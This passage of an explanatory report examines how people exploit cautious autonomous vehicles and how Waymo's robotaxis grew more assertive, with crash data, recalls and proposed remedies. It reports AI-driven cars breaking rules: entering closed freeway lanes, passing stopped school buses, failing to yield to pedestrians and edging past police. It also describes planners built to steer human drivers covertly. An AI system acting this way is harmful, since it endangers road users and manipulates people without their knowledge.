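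To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers switched off automatic steering after five rounds for another 15 pairs. These pairs gave way no more often in the last five rounds than the researchers estimated they would have with the steering left on (p = 0.826). A further 15 pairs started with manual steering and gave way less as soon as they got automatic steering. This suggests that turn-taking is easier to lose than to build, but five rounds is a short time to build it, and a test with 15 pairs could miss a moderate recovery. The drivers also kept the same partner throughout, so they may have been continuing a routine with that person and might have behaved differently with a stranger.

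*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with another 120 pairs, compared robotic cars with virtual ones on a screen. Pairs with automatic steering never took turns in either setting. People gave way before the collision warning 37.9% of the time without automatic steering and 6.6% of the time with it.

A robotaxi that always avoids a crash does some of what automatic steering did, because a driver who meets it no longer has to read the other car's intentions or signal their own. But in these experiments both people had the same system, and neither was dealing with a separate cautious agent. On a real street, the driver would still need those skills with human drivers and would keep practicing them until robotaxis made up a large share of traffic.

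### Machines that act on people's behalf

People may cooperate more when they decide in advance what a machine will do. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves. They concluded that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about broader goals. If owners choose in advance how their cars drive, a cautious fleet might be closer to how they think people should drive than their own driving is. The finding applies to the people who program the cars, not to the drivers who later encounter them.

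Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found a similar benefit in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. In this game, a group has to pay enough into a common fund or risk losing what its members have left. Each member would prefer the others to pay. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people had artificial agents play for them. The benefit was smaller in mixed groups, where people played alongside agents. People also underestimated how much the agents would contribute.

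Reliable agents can also take over work that people would otherwise do. If a group of six needs three contributors and two members are agents that always contribute, only one of the four people has to contribute. If the two agents never contribute, three of the four people must. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha et al., 2022) modeled this and found that the members who could adapt contributed less when the fixed agents contributed more, especially when the risk was high. In chicken, committed yielders likewise lead other drivers to yield less. Careful AVs might also make it safer for everyone else to be careless at a junction that stays clear as long as enough drivers keep out of the middle. The finding that members contribute less comes from a model, though, and people in the experiment's mixed groups did not simply leave the work to the agents. In the groups that succeeded, people tended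 to contribute more early on.

### From a few cents to a real junction

A player who exploited a partner in Karpus's trust game gained 60 cents. The small stakes may matter less than they seem to, since a driver who pushes ahead of a robotaxi also gains only a few seconds. The larger difference is that someone can be injured on a road, while the worst result in Karpus's version of chicken was zero points. Fear of a crash should make drivers more careful than these players, unless they are confident that the AV will stop.

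In the 2025 follow-up, pairs without automatic steering crashed less often with palm-sized real cars (10.7 to 11.3% of rounds) than with virtual ones (18.7 to 22.7%), although the same money was at stake and nobody could get hurt. People may therefore take more risks in driving simulators than on a road. The effect on turn-taking was less consistent. When drivers could exchange messages, they took turns more often with real cars than with virtual ones (24.7% compared with 17.3%), but without messages they did so less often (4.7% compared with 15.3%).

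Robotaxis also often carry passengers, whereas the AI's points in most of these games benefited nobody. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew another person would receive its earnings. Drivers might likewise take less advantage of a robotaxi if they thought about its passenger. But people in the 2021 study still exploited the AI in the trust game when its earnings went to an institution, so drivers are unlikely to hold back much for the sake of a company's profits.

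A commuter may never meet the same robotaxi twice, but every car in the fleet may run the same software, so lessons from one apply to the rest. If the cars do not recognize or retaliate against someone who cut in yesterday, the commuter learns how they behave, as in a repeated game, but faces no later consequences, as in a one-time game. Players in Karpus's trust game had a similar advantage, since they knew that the machine had cooperated and could not respond.

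Behavior on real roads suggests a weaker effect than the trust game does. In Waymo's recordings, drivers cut in only somewhat closer to its cars than to human-driven ones. Wang and colleagues write that drivers are more likely to deny the right of way at junctions to AVs than to other drivers. They cite a newspaper story about Uber's test cars and a study of people's readiness to bully AVs, which are weaker evidence than the experiments.

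The games with AI partners also don't show whether people who exploit machines go on to treat other people worse. Karpus and colleagues raise the possibility, but each of their participants had only one kind of partner, as did the students in China. A direct test would have people play several rounds with a machine that always cooperates and then a round with a human stranger, and compare them with people who had played only with other people.

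## Robotaxis on city streets and their turn to assertive driving

San Francisco's drivers have shared the streets with Waymo's cars for years, so unlike people who play a single game with a machine, they have had a chance to learn its habits. For most of that time, the cars had a reputation for courteous driving. According to Bindley, they waited at stop signs and reliably let in drivers who were trying to get around someone turning left.

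Some people noticed they could go ahead of robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a TikTok video by Riley Rojas, who loves seeing a Waymo because "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first." This is exploitation, since she knows it is the car's turn.

It is also one anecdote from a video made to entertain. Despite the headline, nobody else in the article describes cutting in. The others are passengers who found the cars timid and Austin residents who found them pushy. The headline is also about whether Waymos are making people worse drivers, but Rojas talked only about how she treats Waymos. In traffic recordings, Alhuraish and colleagues found a milder form of the behavior she described, with drivers cutting in about two meters closer to Waymo's cars than to human-driven ones.

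### "Confidently assertive"

By late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving more assertively. Chris Ludwick, the Waymo director who had pointed out that traffic rules can conflict, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive." He said Waymo needed this to expand its service on San Francisco's very busy streets, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

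Passengers had noticed the problem too. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, used to avoid them for trips downtown. She once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes them downtown and thinks they get around as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a person would.

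Others described cars that yielded less. Marc Schreiber was still in a crosswalk when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he was past its front end. At a multilane four-way stop in Pacific Heights, a Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Seconds later, the Waymo changed lanes without signaling.

The best-documented violation is a U-turn that a Waymo made under a no-U-turn sign in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, one night in September 2025. Two police officers who were looking for drunk drivers saw it, pulled the car over and spoke through its speaker to a very apologetic Waymo employee. They could not write a ticket because California police had no power to cite a car without a driver. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* describes rules that now let police cite the company for moving violations.

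The evidence for rolling stops is much weaker. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo slow down at an intersection without fully stopping. Waymo replied that it designs its cars to come to a full stop. InsideEVs mentions a video from Austin titled "Waymo running a stop sign", in which the car waits behind another driver and then turns without stopping again. Austin residents commenting on the video said they had seen other Waymos run stop signs, and one guessed that the cars had become "15% more aggressive".

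In these reports, the cars became less cautious in all three ways. They yielded less readily, left less room and broke some written rules. Waymo acknowledged that its cars yield less readily and that they now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck. Ludwick would not comment on specific violations, so it is unclear which were deliberate and which were mistakes.

### People changed the machine

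The hope that careful robotaxis will improve human driving depends on the cars staying careful long enough for people to adjust, but the cars became more assertive first. Models of committed minorities do not cover this case, because the minority in them never changes its behavior.

Exploitation may have played a fairly small part. Ludwick talked about busy streets and disruption. Bindley's comparison of the cars to a rule-following nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him is her own interpretation. The people unloading furniture in front of Jeffries' Waymo had broken a parking rule, but they were not exploiting the car, which had to wait behind them because it would not break any rule itself. Where everyone bends the rules a little, an agent that never does can get stuck even when no one is trying to take advantage of it.

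Some Austin residents had another explanation, with one joking on Reddit that the AI had learned to drive like an Austin driver. In that case, the cars would be copying human drivers, the reverse of what people hoped for. Ludwick's description of a change the company wanted is better evidence than a guess on Reddit, but in both explanations, people's driving shapes how the cars drive.

A company can update a whole fleet much faster than people can learn about the change, because people learn from one encounter at a time. Schreiber said the accelerating car took him "off guard." A driver who learned in 2024 that Waymos always wait may still push ahead of one in 2026, when the car is more likely to have started moving. The car should still brake, but with less room than the driver expects.

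The change also makes older measurements less useful. In 2024, Rahmani and colleagues published a comparison of Waymo's and Lyft's cars at all-way stops, so their results describe Waymo's earlier driving style. People may now go ahead of Waymo's cars less often.

Some of the new assertiveness could also weaken the custom of taking turns at four-way stops, because a robotaxi that goes at the same time as the car beside it to avoid waiting ignores the order of arrival.

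### Crashes per mile

The strongest independent evidence on the cars' safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American insurers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compares driverless Waymos with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, the Waymos were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police.

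Most of the work went into making the crash data for robotaxis and human drivers comparable. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal government, while about half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was not engaged, which left 736 crashes involving several companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not.

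Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. They included 89 Waymo crashes, 64 of which happened during about 50 million miles of driverless operation. The study's result implies that human drivers would have had roughly 200 such crashes over the same distance.

The result varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. There were only 64 crashes across the four cities, so chance could account for some of the variation. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may also reflect inconsistencies in what counts as a crash people would report.

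The overall figure also depends on which crashes are judged reportable. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard to the companies' crash descriptions. It classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 60%. That is still a large difference, and the IIHS study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, which take less judgment to classify.

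The data end in 2024, before people noticed the more assertive style. Waymo's own figures do not suggest that the change made its cars more dangerous. In late 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and in September 2026 it reported 95% fewer serious crashes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But Waymo's published totals include years of driving in the earlier style, so a small decline in safety would take time to show up in them.

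### Seventy-eight serious crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the crash reports that Waymo filed with federal regulators between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Driverless Waymos were involved in 78 crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, over what was probably more than 100 million miles.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
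| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nobody hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or a traffic light. In six others, it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Some of the drivers behind may have expected it to roll through a stop sign, as many people do, while others may have been looking at their phones. The counts don't distinguish crashes caused by an unfamiliar driving style from those caused by ordinary inattention.

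When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that Waymo had not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four drivers got around it safely, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

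In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was running a red light, and the cyclist hit the car. The cyclist might have passed safely if the car had kept moving. Two other Waymos were rear-ended after stopping for no clear reason. A collision in Santa Monica may be an exception to this pattern. A Waymo there hit a child near a school during drop-off time. The car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, but it's unclear whether it should have been going more slowly to begin with.

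Several of these crashes happened in the months when people were complaining about pushy Waymos. Making a car more assertive in routine traffic, for example by having it start more quickly at a four-way stop, does not keep it from freezing when it meets something unexpected.

The reports are Waymo's own accounts, but other evidence also indicates that these cars seldom hit the vehicle ahead. Jang studied the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. The driverless cars hit another vehicle in about one crash for every eight in which another vehicle hit them, a ratio of 0.121. For human-driven vehicles as a group, the ratio is 1.

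That ratio would also fall if the cars braked abruptly and so got hit more often. Jang found no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones. This is only partly reassuring, since a car that brakes hard for no good reason may still be moving when someone hits it. In other kinds of crash, driverless cars were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. For example, in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, driverless cars were stationary 65% of the time and human-driven cars 6%.

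Crash reports also leave out cases where a robotaxi only frightened or delayed people. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarizes a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents from complaints, police records, lawsuits and videos. Some Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, and San Francisco officials said police often had to deal with stalled cars. Waymo said that such incidents happen on a tiny fraction of its rides. The collection does not give a rate, but it shows that people meet both timid and pushy Waymos on the same streets.

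### How people drive toward one another

None of these figures show whether people have begun to treat other human drivers differently. The IIHS study compares Waymos with human drivers in the same cities, so its baseline would include any influence robotaxis had on those drivers. Its results imply that human drivers had about 4 reportable crashes per million miles and Waymos about 1.3. If the human rate rose to 5 because people drove worse, Waymo's advantage would grow from 68% to 74% without any change in its cars. The advantage would shrink if people copied the careful cars and crashed less.

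Any such influence was probably small during those years. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the study, so Waymo accounted for roughly one mile in every 4,400. The share was higher on some downtown streets, and these averages could easily hide a change confined to a few neighborhoods.

No published study appears to have measured how people's speeding, yielding or crashes with each other changed in districts with many robotaxis. The nearest evidence, such as the work on cut-ins, concerns how people treat the robotaxis themselves. *Investigating Robotaxi Crash Severity with Geographical Random Forest and the Urban Environment* (2025) maps 496 crashes in San Francisco between 2019 and 2024 and finds a cluster around downtown, but all of them involved an AV, so the map doesn't show how human drivers behave toward each other there.

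A useful study would compare human drivers' speeds and stopping before and after robotaxis arrived, in districts that got many robotaxis and in similar districts that got few. The comparison districts matter because police enforcement, road construction and the number of commuters also affect how people drive.

Crash rates per mile also leave out changes in how much people travel. In Streetsblog NYC (2026), the journalist David Zipper warns that robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or give up public transit. At the IIHS study's rates, robotaxis would have more crashes than they prevented only if they drove more than three miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. Robotaxi trips that replace train rides or walks don't prevent any crashes by human drivers, so any crashes on those trips add to the total.

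### Deliberate attacks

One of the 78 crashes in the Understanding AI review looks intentional. According to Waymo's report, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, which stopped. The SUV then backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again.

The first part could have been ordinary queue-jumping, but the driver gained nothing by backing into the Waymo twice. Because the Waymo stopped readily, the driver had a stationary target. The same kind of driver might also attack a person in a road-rage incident, so we can't conclude from one case that this driver chose the car because it was driverless.

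The review also can't show how common harassment is, because it covers only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. It would miss slashed tires, broken sensors and people who stand in front of a car to stop it.

### Closed lanes and police orders

In 2026, Waymo got into trouble because some of its cars broke rules that most human drivers obey. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By spring 2026, some of its cars were driving into construction zones.

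Waymo described 13 cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in June 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In six cases, all in April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

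In the second explanation, one kind of caution caused the violation. A program that puts too much weight on avoiding nearby vehicles might steer into a closed lane because closed lanes usually have little traffic.

Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and updated its software. In late July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the cars would soon return. Its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released another update on November 6 to reduce the problem, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later.

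Another incident on November 6 involved a rule that drivers mostly learn from each other. The California Highway Patrol had stopped traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris from the road. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a Waymo edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and went back to the line after officers blocked its way. The human drivers who waited were more conservative than the robotaxi. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused at first by a similar police maneuver but staying behind the police anyway, and argues that driving is a social behavior as well as a matter of rules.

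California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety." By November 17, Waymo had also paused freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

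Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software for this problem. Federal regulators were also investigating Waymos that had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Most of these incidents happened after the company thought it had fixed the fault.

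There is little evidence that the assertive style caused these incidents. Waymo had only recently opened freeway rides to the public, so its cars were also meeting more freeway closures. In June, Waymo blamed failures to recognize construction zones and misplaced priorities, and California's regulator objected to the entries themselves. Still, a driver who has watched a Waymo pass a school bus has less reason to treat its full stops and steady speed as a model of good driving.

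People can honk at a robotaxi, but only the company can change how it drives. Drivers and passengers gave Waymo reasons to make its cars less patient, and regulators then penalized it when the cars broke rules. On November 30, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes. In the meantime, it was keeping driverless cars off freeways, but it planned to continue testing there with a trained specialist in each car.

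## Ways to make a cautious agent harder to exploit

Waymo made its cars harder to exploit by making them more assertive toward everyone, including a pedestrian who had not finished crossing. A more selective remedy would disadvantage only the people who exploit the cars. Engineers and lawyers have proposed several such remedies but have tried hardly any on real roads.

### Punishing a bully with delay

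Players who expect to meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating in later encounters, a result known in game theory as the folk theorem. On a road, punishment without limits could include ramming the other car. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore looked for a punishment that is safe and burdens the punisher as little as possible.

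In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower then chooses the best reply. Here the AV leads and the human driver follows. Let A be the AV's expected reward, B the driver's, and θ the most the driver may receive while being punished. The AV chooses the policy that maximizes A, given the driver's best reply, while keeping B ≤ θ.

A program can find this policy by working backward from the end of the game, as in sequential chicken. For each position, it records the most the AV can earn for each amount the driver might earn. At the starting position, it picks the entry where the AV earns the most and the driver earns no more than θ.

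The Brown University researchers tried this on a virtual one-lane bridge. A person and an AV approached from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. The person earned 13 cents for crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds it took. A person could bully the AV by driving onto the bridge out of turn, which forced a cautious AV to back off.

In a simplified version of the game, the driver earns about 12 cents if the AV yields and 10 if the AV goes first. The AV can push the driver's reward below 10 cents only by going first and then lingering on the bridge. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents, which meant blocking the driver for 18 seconds. An AV that maximized only its own reward would always go first without lingering, and one that minimized the driver's reward would never leave the bridge.

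The AV punished only drivers who had bullied it in the previous round, and went back to cooperating once they stopped. It honked while a driver was bullying it and throughout each round in which it punished one. Without the horn, people did not understand what the AV was reacting to.

In the user study, 55 people recruited online each played 20 rounds, 18 with an AV that always backed off and 37 with the punishing one. About 15% of each group never bullied the AV. The table shows what the others did.

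| | AV that always backed off | AV that punished |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied it once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied it more than once | 16 | 17 |

The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016). More than half of the people who bullied the punishing AV did so again, but most of them stopped within a few rounds. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn, although people's comments afterward were mostly about the delay.

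People who faced the AV that always backed off knew they were being unfair. Only 32% of them called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the other group, while 91% called the AV's driving fair. Even so, the AV's yielding did not shame them into taking turns.

### Whether a safe car can threaten anyone

Charles Fox, one of the researchers behind sequential chicken, thinks every vehicle needs some kind of threat. In a submission to the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which began consulting on self-driving vehicles in 2018, he wrote that to make any progress, a vehicle must be able to hit others "or otherwise inflict some other negative utility".

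The bridge experiment suggests that the threat of a delay can be enough to deter exploitation. A person who threatens to waste 18 seconds of their own time may not follow through, but a program does whatever its designers have committed it to. A car that would never hit anyone can therefore still credibly threaten to get in the way.

Blocking a driver who pushes ahead also delays other people. At a cent for every two seconds, pushing ahead saved the driver about four seconds, and the punishment took 18. If five cars were waiting behind each of the two on a real bridge, the block would delay the 12 vehicles by a total of 3.6 minutes. The AV's passenger would also lose 18 seconds, and might prefer a robotaxi company whose cars didn't retaliate. Deliberate blocking could also be illegal. According to the Scottish Law Commission, obstructing free passage along a highway is already an offense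 in Britain.

Punishment also works only if the AV meets the same driver again and recognizes them. By the figures above, a bully gains about 2 cents, then loses about 9 in the next round because they earn 2 instead of an average of 11. Bullying is therefore profitable unless the chance of punishment is above about 22% (2/9). In the experiment, it was 100%. A San Francisco driver might not have another close encounter with a robotaxi for days, and the company would have to track license plates across its fleet to recognize drivers who had pushed in before.

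An AV on a real street could easily punish the wrong person. On the bridge, everyone could see who had started closer, but at an all-way stop, a driver may go ahead of an AV only because it hesitated, as probably happened often with Lyft's cars in Palo Alto. Computing the right punishment would also be harder. The efficient method works when players take turns and nothing happens by chance. Cooper and colleagues do not expect there to be one for games with simultaneous moves or random events.

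### Steering the other driver

An ordinary self-driving program predicts where other cars will go and plans around them. An influence-aware planner also predicts how other drivers would respond to each move the car could make, and chooses one that should produce the response its designers want. Human drivers do something similar when they inch forward at a four-way stop to show they are about to go.

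Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, adapted a method that earlier researchers had used to make robot "dogs" keep "sheep" out of a protected zone. The designers first express their goal as a quantity h that is negative until the goal is met. If they want the driver behind to go no faster than 30 meters per second, then h = 30 − v, where v is that driver's speed. The program then requires that

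dh/dt + ph ≥ 0,

where p is a positive number that sets how hard it pushes. Suppose the driver is going 35 meters per second and p is 0.1 per second. Then h is −5, so it must rise by at least 0.5 per second, which means the driver must slow by 0.5 meters per second every second. The requirement relaxes as the driver approaches the target. At the minimum rate, the driver would still be about 1.8 meters per second too fast after ten seconds.

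The program uses the Intelligent Driver Model to work out how the AV should change its own speed to make the other driver slow down by the required amount. If several responses would work, it picks the one that needs the least acceleration and braking.

In one test, a simulated tailgater followed the AV along a single-lane highway. The AV tried to lengthen the tailgater's following distance and limit their speed and acceleration. Over 100 runs, the tailgater's acceleration changed less abruptly than behind an AV that drove normally, which Chari and colleagues take as a sign of less aggressive driving. In another test, AVs on a three-lane highway guided drivers into lanes with others who wanted to drive at a similar speed, and average speed rose.

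The human drivers in these tests were all simulated with the same formula that the planner used to predict them. The planner also knew their preferences, apart from some random noise. The tests therefore show that the method can steer drivers who react as expected. A real tailgater might respond to a slowing AV by moving closer or honking, and on most highways could pass it. Chari and colleagues cite other work in which the AV first makes small probing moves and learns a driver's style from the reactions.

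Even if the method works on real people, it produces pacing rather than a new norm, because the tailgater's preferences stay the same. People might also object to a car that manages them without their knowledge, especially if its goals are selfish. Fox told the Scottish Law Commission that, in informal talks, a car maker whose brand people associate with "assertiveness and masculinity" had shown some interest in programming its cars to deal with other road users in the same spirit.

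### Insisting on a turn

An AV can resist exploitation without retaliating later by cooperating conditionally. It gives way when it is the other driver's turn, takes its own turn, and stops being generous to a driver who won't reciprocate. Cooper's AV did this too, but added a penalty in the next round.

A simpler version would need no memory. The cautious AV in the bridge game lost its turn because it reversed as soon as a driver came toward it. The driver stood to gain about four seconds by bullying, so if the AV had stopped and stayed put for slightly longer than that, it would have cancelled the gain. A stationary car endangers nobody, and the penalty is immediate, so it would work even on a driver who never meets the AV again. Cooper and colleagues did not test this. It also works only where the AV already occupies the space the other driver wants. At a wide junction, a driver who cuts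 across in front has passed before the AV can block the way.

The closest evidence comes from the experiment with students in China, where people cooperated with fair agents about as much as with each other, and less with agents that almost always cooperated. But those agents could talk, while an AV mostly has to show what it will do through its speed and position.

Insisting on a turn also requires both sides to agree on whose turn it is. A driver who believes they arrived first will see the AV's firmness as rudeness and may retaliate at the next junction. A conditional cooperator should therefore overlook some apparent offenses. It also has to yield whenever the other driver isn't going to stop, so a sufficiently reckless driver will always get to go first.

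### Unmarked cars

An AV can also avoid exploitation by looking like every other car. According to an October 2016 Observer headline cited in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, the first self-driving cars would be unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't try to bully them. The Delft simulator study supports this reasoning, since people took smaller gaps in front of defensive AVs than less defensive ones only when they could recognize the AVs.

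Concealing that a car is an AV doesn't slow it down, but it deprives other people of information. If a pedestrian with the right of way waits at a crosswalk for fear of a careless driver, an unmarked AV benefits from a fear that a marking could have removed.

Several respondents to the 2018 consultation raised labeling, although it was not one of the questions. Driverless Futures, a British social science project, told the Scottish Law Commission that some developers oppose labels because people might behave differently around a labeled car and stop it from working properly. Against this, the project cited the computer scientist Toby Walsh's "Turing Red Flag" law, which requires designers to make an autonomous system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system" and requires the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. British research funders had adopted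 a similar principle, that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Visteon, a car electronics company, added that people such as police officers may need to know whether a car is driving itself when the person in the driver's seat has their hands off the wheel.

A registry of AV license plates would let police identify AVs without showing other drivers which cars to cut off, but it would not satisfy Walsh, whose rule is about the people the machine deals with. The debate makes little practical difference for robotaxis as long as they carry visible sensors on the roof. It matters more for privately owned AVs, which manufacturers could make look like ordinary cars. Other drivers might also mistake the caution of these cars for ordinary good driving and copy it.

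### Cameras, fines and street design

An AV records its surroundings, so it could leave punishment to the authorities. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation center, suggested making it illegal to obstruct AVs and using their sensor data to help prosecute offenders. The taxi company Addison Lee and the law firm Kennedys made similar suggestions in their responses to the Scottish Law Commission.

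Recordings could make modest fines effective. In the earlier crossing example, a fine worth 20 with a one-in-ten chance of being caught deterred a pedestrian who stood to gain 1. If video raised the chance to one in two, a fine of 4 would deter them just as well. This is more practical for drivers, whose cars have license plates, than for pedestrians. Identifying pedestrians would take something like facial recognition, which is a large loss of privacy just to keep robotaxis on schedule.

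Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, strongly opposed any law that would stop people from crossing roads wherever they want. Local authority officers in charge of rights of way pointed out that most rural roads in Britain have no sidewalk, so people have to walk on the road. A jaywalking law could cut off the footpaths that these roads connect.

New offenses may not be necessary for the worst behavior. The Scottish Law Commission lists existing offenses that cover damaging vehicles, tampering with them and interfering with them dangerously. It asked whether re-enacting some of these specifically for AVs would make clear that the behavior is unacceptable. Re-enacting them might strengthen what Bicchieri calls normative expectations, because lawmakers can use a law to express disapproval that an AV cannot.

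Planners can also keep AVs and crowds apart. Respondents suggested that AVs could use traffic alerts to avoid large groups of pedestrians, and that the rules should define where pedestrians and cyclists have priority. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, wanted the government to consider what powers highway authorities would need to create AV-only roads or lanes if AVs became common. Few people could exploit an AV in its own lane, but few could learn from its example either, and other road users would lose the space.

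Deliberate harassment calls for a different approach, because the harasser may enjoy the car's reaction. A horn meant to teach a driver why he is losing money could entertain someone who is blocking the car for fun. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore and colleagues describe griefing, from playful to aggressive, that they saw in field studies with a car whose driver was hidden. They offer design principles for dealing with it, but call them speculative and mean them to start a discussion. They cite, among other works, a patent application for detecting when people are bullying an AV and a study of how social robots might escape from children who abuse them, though a car stuck in traffic has fewer escape routes than a robot in an open space.

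### How assertive British law lets a car be

Any of these remedies has to be legal. In 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart asked whether AVs should ever exceed the speed limit "within current accepted tolerances". British police guidelines suggest fining drivers only when they exceed the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

No respondent wanted AVs to go much faster than the speed limit on ordinary roads, but the Scottish Law Commission reports that about half thought the limit should not be absolute. Some wanted AVs to be able to speed up briefly to avoid a collision. Others worried about how AVs would fit in with traffic. Transport Canada noted that speed differences between vehicles can cause crashes, and the insurer Zurich thought that slow AVs might frustrate other drivers and make roads less safe.

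Opponents saw AVs as a chance to improve on local habits. Jonathan Flower, a transport researcher, argued that society had chosen not to enforce its own rules and that AVs could help address this. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, said the tolerance exists to allow for inaccurate old speedometers and moments of human inattention, which are not problems for an AV. Transport Systems Catapult warned that any tolerance would "effectively become the new limit" as manufacturers competed for customers. This argument is strong if drivers copy the cars around them, because a fleet doing 35 in a 30 zone would help make that speed normal.

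The commissions also asked whether an AV should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who does not move faces some chance of injury. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly against it and about 30 argued in favor, mostly with conditions. Deafblind UK pointed out that some people cannot see or hear the car coming or get out of its way. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, thought edging would probably be necessary in most city centers because of how people already behave.

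Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, drew the most useful distinction, between edging forward to encourage people to give way and letting a car touch someone. A car that creeps at walking pace and stops before contact can signal that it is trying to get through without compromising anyone's safety. But pedestrians would eventually learn that it always stops, and it would get stuck in crowds again. Apollo also suggested, "for the sake of provoking debate", increasingly insistent warning sounds or a spray of water ahead of the car.

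The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles (AVs) at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, which the department published for consultation in June. Under the draft, AVs should follow traffic laws, speed limits and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, behave in ways that other road users understand, and be considerate around pedestrians. The draft does not include the 10% plus 2 mph tolerance, require labels or mention edging.

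The minister weighs these considerations when deciding whether an AV is safe enough to authorize, so they leave some room for judgment. But a car that routinely exceeded the speed limit to fit in would be hard to reconcile with them. Any human drivers the draft compares AVs with should be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so the standard is how people should drive, even if most don't. On a street where most drivers speed, driving predictably conflicts with the rule on speed limits, because the driver behind expects the AV to go faster.

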